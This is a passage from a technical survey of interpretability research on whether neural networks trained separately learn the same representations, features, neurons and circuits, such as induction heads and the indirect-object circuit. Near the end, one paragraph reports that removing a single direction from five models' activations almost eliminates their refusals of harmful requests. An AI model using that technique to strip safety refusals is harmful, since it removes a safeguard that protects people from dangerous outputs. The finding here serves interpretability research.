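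Models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). If models converged because they represented reality correctly, one would expect the opposite. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work alike. This explanation would fit the argument that demanding tasks have fewer solutions, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

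Several of these numbers are hard to interpret. Usama and Chang used CKA without Gröger and colleagues' correction, on groups of about 200 questions, far fewer than the thousands of dimensions per layer that models of this size typically have. Untrained models had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high score is weak evidence that training made models alike. The low score in late layers may partly reflect the models' different vocabularies, since those layers prepare the next token. The study took all activations from the last token of the question, before the models had written anything, so it didn't compare the models' written reasoning steps.

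Another of their experiments tested whether shared information affects what models output. A classifier trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. Shared information can evidently have little influence on the output, although a classifier this weak may have missed the directions that matter.

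Wilam (2026) argues in *What, Where, and How* that universality covers several questions with different answers. Wilam compared two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on language elements such as loops and imports, 58 from Python and 57 from Rust. For each element, Wilam found the neurons that were active in every prompt where the keyword did its normal job, then removed those that were also active when the word appeared only in a comment or a name. The share that remained measures how much dedicated circuitry the element has.

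The elements that had the most in one model largely had the most in the other, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. For both languages, the share peaked in different layers, around 17 to 19 in Qwen and 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. It also built up differently for some Python keywords, with a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3 of Qwen that DeepSeek lacked.

The agreement may come partly from the programming languages themselves, because the share depends heavily on how ambiguous a keyword is outside its normal role. These "circuits" are also sets of active neurons, without the connections between them, so the same ranking doesn't show that the two models process a loop the same way. Wilam speculates that training may have several equally good solutions, which represent the same things but compute with them differently.

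## Whether the same features recur in different models

Similarity scores for whole layers don't identify which features two models share. Two models might give an input the same nearest neighbours because they share a few broad features or thousands of narrow ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers match individual units in one model with units in another. They started with neurons, which they could read without any extra tool, and later turned to the entries of SAE dictionaries.

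### Universal neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds, in small and medium sizes. They matched each neuron in one copy with the most correlated neuron in each of the others, measuring correlation across 100 million tokens. Li and colleagues had matched neurons in image classifiers the same way.

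With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation can be well above zero even if no two neurons have the same function. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the matching with random mixtures of each layer's neurons, which roughly rotates the layer's axes. A neuron's excess correlation is its average best correlation with real neurons minus its average best correlation with the mixtures. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. For example, a neuron with averages of 0.70 and 0.30 would not qualify, because its excess is 0.40.

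In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but it was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Neurons with a close match in one copy usually had one in the others too.

The universal neurons tended to be inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. The inputs to the other neurons roughly followed a bell curve, as a mixture of many signals would. Some universal neurons respond to a particular letter, to any token that follows a comma, or to medical text. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that raise or lower the probability of a set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others that make the whole prediction more or less certain.

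Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used 5 million tokens to follow five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through training to 5.7% three quarters of the way through. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and this proportion was highest in the last two layers, at over 90%. The share of universal neurons depends heavily on the cutoff for counting a neuron as universal. At the last checkpoint, it was 11.3% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6.

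Setting the universal neurons' outputs to zero raised the loss and changed the models' predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues report that removing all the other neurons had very little effect. This is hard to believe, since those would be about 94% of the total, and the control group may have been smaller than the description suggests. The experiment shows that the models rely on their universal neurons, but how much more they rely on them than on the others is uncertain.

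Even a share as low as 1% leaves room for many shared features, since SAEs can find features that no single neuron represents.

### How to match dictionary entries

Two SAEs trained on the same layer describe directions in the same space, so one can compare the directions themselves. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of unit length. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Most studies count two entries as a match if their similarity is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. A match this close is very unlikely to arise by chance, because random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

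The entries of a dictionary have no fixed order, so researchers also need a rule for pairing them across dictionaries. Some match each entry to its most similar counterpart, even if another entry has the same match. Others use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose entry A₁ has similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 to B₁ and B₂, and A₂ has similarities of 0.85 and 0.10. The first rule matches both A₁ and A₂ to B₁. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, because that pairing totals 1.65 and the other totals 1.00.

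An entry's encoder weights also form a direction. A stricter rule pairs the entries twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counts a match only if both pairings join the same two entries and both similarities are at least 0.7.

The choice of matching rule can greatly change the match rate. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs from three seeds on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of the entries had a counterpart with a decoder similarity above 0.7, but only 1.7% met the stricter rule. Published match rates based on different rules therefore can't be ranked against one another.

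Cosine similarity can't be used to compare entries from two separately trained language models, because the models' layers use different axes. Researchers instead run both models on the same text and correlate the entries' activations token by token. Both models must split text into the same tokens for this to work.

### Similar features in different language models

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used this method on two models with different designs. Pythia-160M is a transformer, whereas Mamba carries a running summary of the text from one token to the next instead of using attention heads. They trained an SAE on each layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature that correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens.

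The average of these best correlations was 0.74, and more than 30% of the entries had one above 0.95. Neurons matched in the same way showed almost no similarity. Matched entries also tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature from layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one from around layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied whether matched features also have similar relations to one another. For instance, two models might both have features for all twelve months, but these might be close together in one model and scattered in the other. Lan and colleagues first paired features by correlation, then applied two measures to the directions of the paired features.

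The first measure, SVCCA, finds weighted sums of the coordinates in each model that correlate as highly as possible across the pairs. For middle layers of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, it gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The second measure correlates the distances between features in one model with the corresponding distances in the other, and gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. The agreement between distances is well above chance but still weak, much as You and colleagues found for the distances between inputs.

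These scores describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded most strongly to punctuation or spaces, kept only pairs whose features shared a word among their five most activating tokens, and removed pairs in which several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. A high score therefore means that the matched features are arranged similarly, but does not show that most features have a match.

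The results also varied by subject. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 emotion features scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs within the group. For 21 country features in two generations of Gemma, the score was 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.07). No comparison involving a model's first layer passed the test.

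### Disagreement that comes from the SAE

The features an SAE learns also depend on its own seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their initial weights, but by the stricter rule they shared only 42% of their entries. For SAEs with 131,072 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

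The share of unmatched entries fell only slowly as Paulo and Belrose added more seeds. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Suppose a comparison between two models leaves 60% of entries unmatched. If two SAEs trained on a single model leave 58% unmatched, as in the Pythia experiment, nearly all of the apparent difference between the models could come from the SAEs.

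Wang and colleagues controlled for this by comparing two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. The average best correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.76 for a second Pythia model trained from another seed and 0.74 for Mamba. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 therefore occurred even with a single model. Changing the model's seed lowered the score by a further 0.05, and changing its design lowered it by only another 0.02. The comparison somewhat favours Mamba, whose 24 layers supplied twice as many candidate entries as Pythia's 12. SAEs also miss some of a model's features, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these may be the ones that differ.

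The opposite error is also possible, since two SAEs can look alike only because they started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, had the same seed. They suspect this explains why another team found closely matching features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) provides another likely example. It studies language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters before and after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. Two entries counted as a match if each was the other's nearest counterpart and their decoder similarity was at least 0.7. Only 1.1% to 3.9% of entries matched between SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds, but up to 84% matched between a model and a copy with 20% of its weights pruned.

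Borobia and colleagues treat the seed-to-seed rate as the noise level and conclude that the much higher rate reflects features surviving the pruning. But they used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons. If both SAEs started from that seed, the high rate may partly reflect their shared starting weights.

### Unstable entries in stable subspaces

When an entry in one SAE doesn't reappear in a second, the second SAE may not capture that part of the activations, or may represent it with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to find out which by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each entry in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained an entry whose decoder similarity to it was at least 0.7.

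On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of the entries were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. In the same experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, but automatically generated explanations of the entries could still score well. A plausible explanation therefore does not guarantee that a feature will recur.

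Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable entries concentrate in a subspace that hardly changes with the seed. The main directions of one SAE's unstable entries described another SAE's unstable entries almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. This resembles two pairs of neurons that share a plane but use different axes. If the inputs spread over the plane without favouring any two directions, they don't determine which two an SAE learns, so different SAEs can learn different ones.

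To check that this could happen, they built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had independent directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the first 80 nearly every time, but their entries for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The experiment shows that this mechanism can make entries unstable, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every case in a real model. The subspace in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 (59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions), so two SAEs can share it and still differ a great deal.

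### Dictionaries of different sizes and from different data

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries had a smaller percentage of entries in common, and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. But the number of shared entries can rise even as the percentage falls. For example, 30% of 131,072 entries is about 39,000, nearly three times as many as 42% of 32,768, although the two percentages come from different models.

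Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, developed a theory of such a core. They assume that a model builds each representation as a sum of a few directions from a very large fixed set, which they call atoms. Under further assumptions about how the atoms combine, they prove that a good dictionary with m entries must contain a close match for atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

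Here pᵢ is the probability that atom i is active in an input, T(m) is the sum of these probabilities for all atoms outside the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary makes T(m) smaller, so it should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary four times as large guarantees twice as many.

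Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the entries in the 4,096-entry dictionary had a match in all five larger dictionaries.

They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 25% and 57% of the entries matched, even counting only pairs in which neither entry had another possible partner. For comparison, they matched principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a dataset varies most. At most 15% of these matched, and the median was 1%. Similar data alone would presumably have made the principal components match too, so the difference supports the view that SAEs pick up something more general than the statistics of one collection.

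The theory also had to explain why broad features in a small dictionary are often replaced by several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues predicted that the broad features should return if the dictionary keeps growing. A feature for words that begin with "a" did get worse in medium-sized dictionaries and better again in the largest. But the dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more entries per text, so the limit on entries may have caused it. All these comparisons were between dictionaries for the same embedding model, so they don't show whether two models have the same atoms.

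### More data and other remedies

SAEs trained on too little data look less reproducible than they could be. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of entries that strictly matched the reference rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9%. With much less data than the reference, SAEs already reconstructed the activations almost as well, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are reproducible.

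This probably explains part of the very low match rate that Borobia and colleagues found, since they trained on only 1.5 million tokens, less than a five-thousandth of what Paulo and Belrose used. Ghosh and colleagues' own rates may be too high, because their SAEs seem to have shared starting weights. In two of the three example pairs they print, the entry has the same position in both dictionaries.

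More data doesn't remove the problem entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

The type of SAE also matters. The table gives their results for four types on the same GPT-2 layer. The first type uses a penalty to keep most entries inactive, and TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active entries. Hierarchical TopK trains for several such numbers at once, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each entry.

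| Type of SAE | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Unstable entries | Stable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The older penalty method is by far the most stable but reconstructs the activations least well. This helps reconcile some earlier results, because the studies that found more than 90% of features shared between seeds used the penalty method and smaller dictionaries, while Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK.

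Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live entries that strictly matched rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left about 90% of the entries dead, with roughly 1,700 of 16,384 still live in one setting. The number of shared entries in that setting therefore grew much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would have learned similar features.

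Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the entries of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the ones most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the resulting dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and explained about as much of the variance. However, this method requires training several SAEs first. They also cite other proposals, such as tying the entries to examples from the data and training on text the model generated.

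A more reproducible dictionary is easier to compare, but it isn't necessarily closer to the features the network uses. If every SAE trained on a given layer had the same seed, they would all agree perfectly, but their agreement would not be evidence about the network.

### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two entries can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs, in which case removing them would have different effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into representations. Li removed a feature from a layer and recorded the change in the network's final output. Li then restored the feature, removed its match from an SAE trained with another seed, and calculated

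error = |second change − first change|² / |first change|²

with both parts summed over 500 images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. If the second change had the right direction but only half the size, for example, the pair would just pass.

Across three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs passed. None passed when Li used SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random or shuffled the matches among trained features. Matching therefore finds features with the same effect far more often than chance, but in some settings most matched pairs fail.

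Li could predict almost all of these outcomes from what the two features add to the layer itself. The error at that point is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ measures how similar the features' patterns of activation are, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. This formula shows how lenient the usual threshold is. If c is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even if the two features are active in exactly the same places and r has its best possible value. To get the error down to 0.25, the product of c and ρ must be at least 0.87. Many of the pairs that other studies count as matches would therefore probably fail a test of this kind, though Li's results are for vision networks and the rates could differ for language models.

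### Which features recur

Frequent features seem to recur more than rare ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable entries in GPT-2 were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Peng and colleagues also found that common features were more likely to persist in larger dictionaries and to match across datasets. This fits Bangachev and colleagues' finding that different models agree more about common words. But some of the entries that Paulo and Belrose couldn't match were active more often than the shared ones.

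Borobia and colleagues found the opposite pattern after pruning. In one model that had lost 30% of its weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 15% of the most frequent fifth did. They suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many features share. Alternatively, rare features may receive few updates during SAE training and stay close to their starting directions, so they would match whenever two SAEs have the same seed.

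Features with a large effect on next-token prediction also recur more often. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some of the stable entries from GPT-2's reconstructed activations worsened the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable entries to compensate for those entries being active less often. The universal neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens also fit this pattern. One would expect this if training mainly constrains the parts of a network that affect its loss.

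The evidence on whether simple features recur more closely than complex ones is mixed. When Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with Mamba, the feature pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and pairs below about 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning. Part of the gap between simple and complex features comes from the measure, because two features can respond to the same theme but differ in how strongly they respond to each example.

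In GPT-2, however, many of the least stable entries were very low-level. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of automatic explanations for unstable entries and 11% of those for stable entries, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Stable entries included single words, groups of synonyms and broader concepts. Simple features evidently do not always recur, and features for whole words seem more reproducible than features for fragments of words.

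Some features that do not recur have clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose found an entry in Pythia that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activity well. The entry paired with it in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Both SAEs were trained on the same network, so a feature's absence from another model's dictionary is weak evidence that the other model lacks it.

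## Whether the same circuits recur in different models

Two models can have the same features but connect them differently, so matching dictionary entries don't show that their circuits match. Most comparisons of circuits in language models use whole attention heads as the components, which removes one source of disagreement because it requires no SAE. But heads are numbered arbitrarily, so researchers have to match them across models by what they do.

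### Induction heads

The best-known head that recurs across language models is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain this with two heads in different layers:

1. At every position, the earlier head copies in information about the previous token. The activations at "sat" then record that "cat" came just before it.
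2. At the second "cat", the induction head searches for an earlier position that records "cat" as its previous token. It finds "sat" and raises the probability of that token.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues could test for it with repeated sequences of random tokens. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and raised the probability of the token it attended to.

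Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models of all sizes with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there, whatever the model's size. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token a probability about 1.5 times as high at the later position, on a geometric average.

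One-layer models never formed induction heads, because heads in the same layer can't use one another's output. To test whether this was what held them back, Olsson and colleagues changed the design. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current position with a list of numbers, called a key, at each earlier position. In the changed models, each head used a mixture of neighbouring keys:

key used at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

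Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. The mixture includes information about the previous token, so the head no longer has to get it from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models also showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier in training.

Knocking out the induction heads in small models greatly reduced their use of earlier text. For large models the evidence was only correlational, with no knockouts and about 15 saved copies per training run. Something else that developed at the same time, such as a general ability to combine the work of several layers, could have caused part of the improvement in using earlier text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supplies some of the missing evidence. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next token of artificial sequences no better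 than chance when their induction heads were removed. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did far worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little or no difference.

Trott also found that previous-token heads appear at the same point in training for every seed of Pythia. Together, these results make the induction head the strongest example of a recurring circuit in language models. However, the test on random tokens identifies a head by its behaviour, so it doesn't show that the head has the same two parts in large models. Induction heads may also be unusually likely to recur, because their formation causes a visible bump in the overall loss curve and few other circuits affect the loss that much.

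### The indirect-object circuit in models of different sizes

The circuit for indirect-object identification has more parts than the induction circuit, so there are more ways for models to differ. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for it in GPT-2 medium and found that it had every kind of head that earlier work had described in GPT-2 small and carried out the same steps.

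The main difference was in the negative mover heads, which lower the probability of the names they attend to. In GPT-2 small, these heads attend to all the names and so work against the right answer, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. GPT-2 medium has one active negative mover, and it attends only to the second mention of the repeated name. Lowering that name's probability favors the right answer, and this head contributed more than any other to the model's preference for it.

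Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the same task in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. They identified the circuit in the smallest model, then measured how much of each step the known kinds of head explained in every model. For the last step, they divided the direct effect of the name movers and the heads that suppress repeated names by the direct effect of all heads. This score was above 70%, and the scores for the earlier steps were generally above 50%. None of the scores changed dramatically once the circuit had formed.

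The individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, while other heads kept the circuit working. A list of the heads made at 20 billion tokens would have been outdated by the end of training, but the description of the algorithm would still have been right.

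The circuits differed somewhat across model sizes. The smallest model relied on induction heads to detect the repeated name, while the larger ones also had heads that specialise in finding duplicates. Larger models also tended to use more components for the same task, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 on four tasks. Tigges and colleagues attribute this to more heads performing the same functions.

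Unlike in GPT-2 small, the heads that suppress repeated names in Pythia help the model, because they lower the wrong name's score. GPT-2 medium's negative mover does the same, so this is not a difference between the GPT-2 and Pythia families.

These results are stronger evidence for a shared algorithm than for a shared circuit. When a score is just above 50%, heads of no known type account for nearly half of a step's effect, and the models could differ in those heads. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the Pythia models share their design and training data, and that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Sun and Toneva later found a congruity of only 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia on this task, which is another reason not to assume that the agreement extends beyond one model family.

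### New seeds

He and colleagues provide the most exact comparison of networks trained from different seeds. For a set S of components, they define the success rate μ(S) as the share of interchange interventions on S that produce the donor's answer. The circuit size for a threshold τ is then

M(τ) = the smallest number of components in any set S with μ(S) > τ

He and colleagues' 30 parity networks, which track whether the number of ones is odd or even, were small enough for an exact calculation. In each test, a network reads three digits, the researchers replace the values of some of its six hidden units with the values those units had after three donor digits, and the network reads three more digits. These nine digits have only 512 possible combinations, so the researchers checked all of them for every set of units. The circuit sizes given earlier, which ranged from two to four units, are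 for a threshold of 90%.

For indirect-object identification, they compared GPT-2 small with the five seed models described earlier. They tested every combination of each model's 14 most influential heads on 2,048 sentence pairs. The table gives the success rate of the best set of each size, in per cent, and the resulting circuit sizes.

| Model | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Four heads | Size at 90% | Size at 95% | Size at 98% |
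|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2 | 46.6 | 90.5 | 98.2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5 | 90.7 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7 | 97.5 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4 | 90.5 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0 | 95.6 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

GPT-2 small needs three heads at the 90% threshold, and each of the five seed models needs two. The seed alone can't explain this difference, because GPT-2 small also had different training data and a different training recipe, and the seed models scale their attention scores differently. Comparing the five seed models with each other is the fair test of what a seed changes. Their circuits are all the same size at 90% and at 98%, but differ in size at 95%, because that threshold happens to fall between the success rates of their best pairs of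 heads.

Because circuit size is measured against a threshold, it can jump during training while accuracy stays about the same. If the success rate of a model's best pair slips from 95.1% to 94.9%, its circuit size at 95% rises from two to three, although almost nothing has changed inside the model. In one seed model, the best pair crossed the 95% mark twice during the second half of training, so the circuit size went from two to three and back while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. In one of the parity networks, the best set of three units rose past 90% between two checkpoints, and the circuit size dropped from four to three.

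The count is also hard to measure when the success rate is close to the threshold. When the best set fell half a percentage point short, some set still passed 38% of the time with estimates from 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. He and colleagues developed a test with a guaranteed error rate of at most 5%, but the number of interventions it needs grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold. With a 90% threshold, confirming that two heads are enough for seed 81, whose best pair scores 97.5%, took a median of 391 interventions. Confirming that three are enough for GPT-2 small, where the success rate is 90.5%, took about 94,000.

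### Circuit size and algorithm

Two networks can use the same algorithm even when there is an exact difference in their circuit sizes. Suppose a network stores whether the count is odd in three units that always agree, and answers with the majority. Copying any two of them from the donor run is enough to produce the donor's answer, so the circuit size is two. A network with five such units has a circuit size of three. Both networks update the same information by the same rule, but the second keeps more copies of it.

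Equal circuit sizes are also poor evidence of a shared algorithm. The comparing and adding networks described earlier, which check whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, both have two hidden units. If we read any output above ½ as 1, copying either unit alone in either network gives the donor's answer for only 11 of the 16 pairs of inputs, while copying both units always gives it. Both networks therefore have a circuit size of two at a threshold of 90%, although one compares its inputs and the other adds them.

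GPT-2 small's third head looks more like an extra copy than a new step, because the original account of the model's circuit puts all three heads in the class that steers the name movers away from the repeated name. Determining whether the pairs in the seed models do the same job would require testing what each head attends to and which later heads use its output. The intervention replaces heads only at the last token, so it misses heads that detect the repetition earlier in the sentence. This is one reason its counts are much smaller than the 26 heads of the original circuit.

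*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes circuits that differ in size but, as far as its tests could detect, compute the same thing. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens that were either common or rare in the training data. The circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. But in every Pythia model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits retained at least 99% of the performance. The tests could detect a real difference, since they found one in small transformers that had learned two separate rules: copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer.

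He and colleagues have shown that one network can concentrate an answer in fewer components than another equally accurate network. This counts against strong universality if a circuit is defined as a particular set of components, but it is compatible with weak universality, which allows each network to implement a common algorithm in its own way.

### Other model families

Comparing model families means varying the design, training data and training method all at once. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers. Qwen models of different sizes had highly consistent circuits, in which a few attention heads write the information needed for the answer. In other families, this information emerged much earlier and was spread over many components. Models from one developer are usually made in similar ways, so it is unclear which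 shared feature of their design or training keeps the Qwen circuits alike.

Qwen models differ on some measures. He and colleagues also tested seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families. To recall a country's capital at the 90% threshold, the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters needs exactly three heads, the one with 1.5 billion needs exactly two, and the one with 3 billion needs exactly three. All three models answer at least 99.9% of the questions correctly.

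Results were more uniform for the refusal of harmful requests. He and colleagues studied five models that refused most such requests, and found that removing a single direction from the residual stream reduced refusal rates from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. This shows that refusal depends on a single direction in each of the five models, but not that the models use the same circuit to decide when to refuse.

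Some studies find that the same tasks share components in models from different families, even when the components are in different places. *Beyond Patching* (2026) used gradients to measure how similarly a model handles 12 tasks, such as comparing numbers, recalling facts and making verbs agree with their subjects. The tasks fell into nearly the same groups in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, except that a task about people's professions was grouped with gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small but stood alone in Pythia. The general-purpose heads were in early layers of GPT-2 small and in middle to late layers of Pythia. Similarly, Wilam found that largely the same programming-language elements had the most dedicated circuitry in two models, though the circuitry was in different layers.

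Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, found a similar regularity in five model families and 29 languages. They copied each attention head's output from a prompt with the right subject and measured how much this restored the right verb form. Within a model, similar heads handled agreement in languages whose verbs change with person and number. The heads used for languages without such endings were less similar to these. English was in between, and was closest to the languages with endings in the third person singular, where its verbs do change ("she walks"). This pattern of sharing between languages recurred across models, but the study did not compare heads directly across models, so it doesn't show that Llama and Gemma, for example, have the same agreement circuit.

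In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues searched directly for circuits shared by two large image models. They trained one dictionary of features across the layers of both models, with penalties that favoured using few features and reproducing each model's outputs. They then pruned the features to find a circuit for each image class, such as "rabbit". The two models' circuits typically had a few hundred features in common, and these alone retained 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features were available to both models but belonged to only one model's circuit.

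Training one dictionary on two models at once may favour features that fit both, so the high percentages could overstate how similar the models were to begin with. This bias is a less likely explanation for a further experiment, in which Thasarathan and colleagues used the shared features to transfer a class from one model to the other without further training of the receiving model. The transfer should fail if the two models processed the class in unrelated ways. The features that only one circuit kept still fit weak universality better than the strong form, because the models used different subsets of a common set of features.

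### Different training data

Few experiments have changed only the training data. Olsson and colleagues trained some of their small models on a second dataset and saw induction heads form in the same way. But the circuit does depend on some properties of the text. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that longer contexts delay the formation of induction heads. It also cites a 2022 finding by Chan and colleagues that learning from context depends on properties of natural language such as burstiness, the tendency of a word to appear in clusters. An induction head is useful only if sequences repeat within a text, so models trained on text without repetition would probably have fewer of them.

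Shared data could also explain why Pythia models of different sizes develop their circuits at similar times. Tigges and colleagues found that name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training at every size they studied. They suggest that models learn tasks in order of how often each one comes up in training, and all Pythia models learn from the same collection of text. If so, models trained on different text could develop the same circuits in a different order, or lack some of them.

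### Overlap between unrelated tasks

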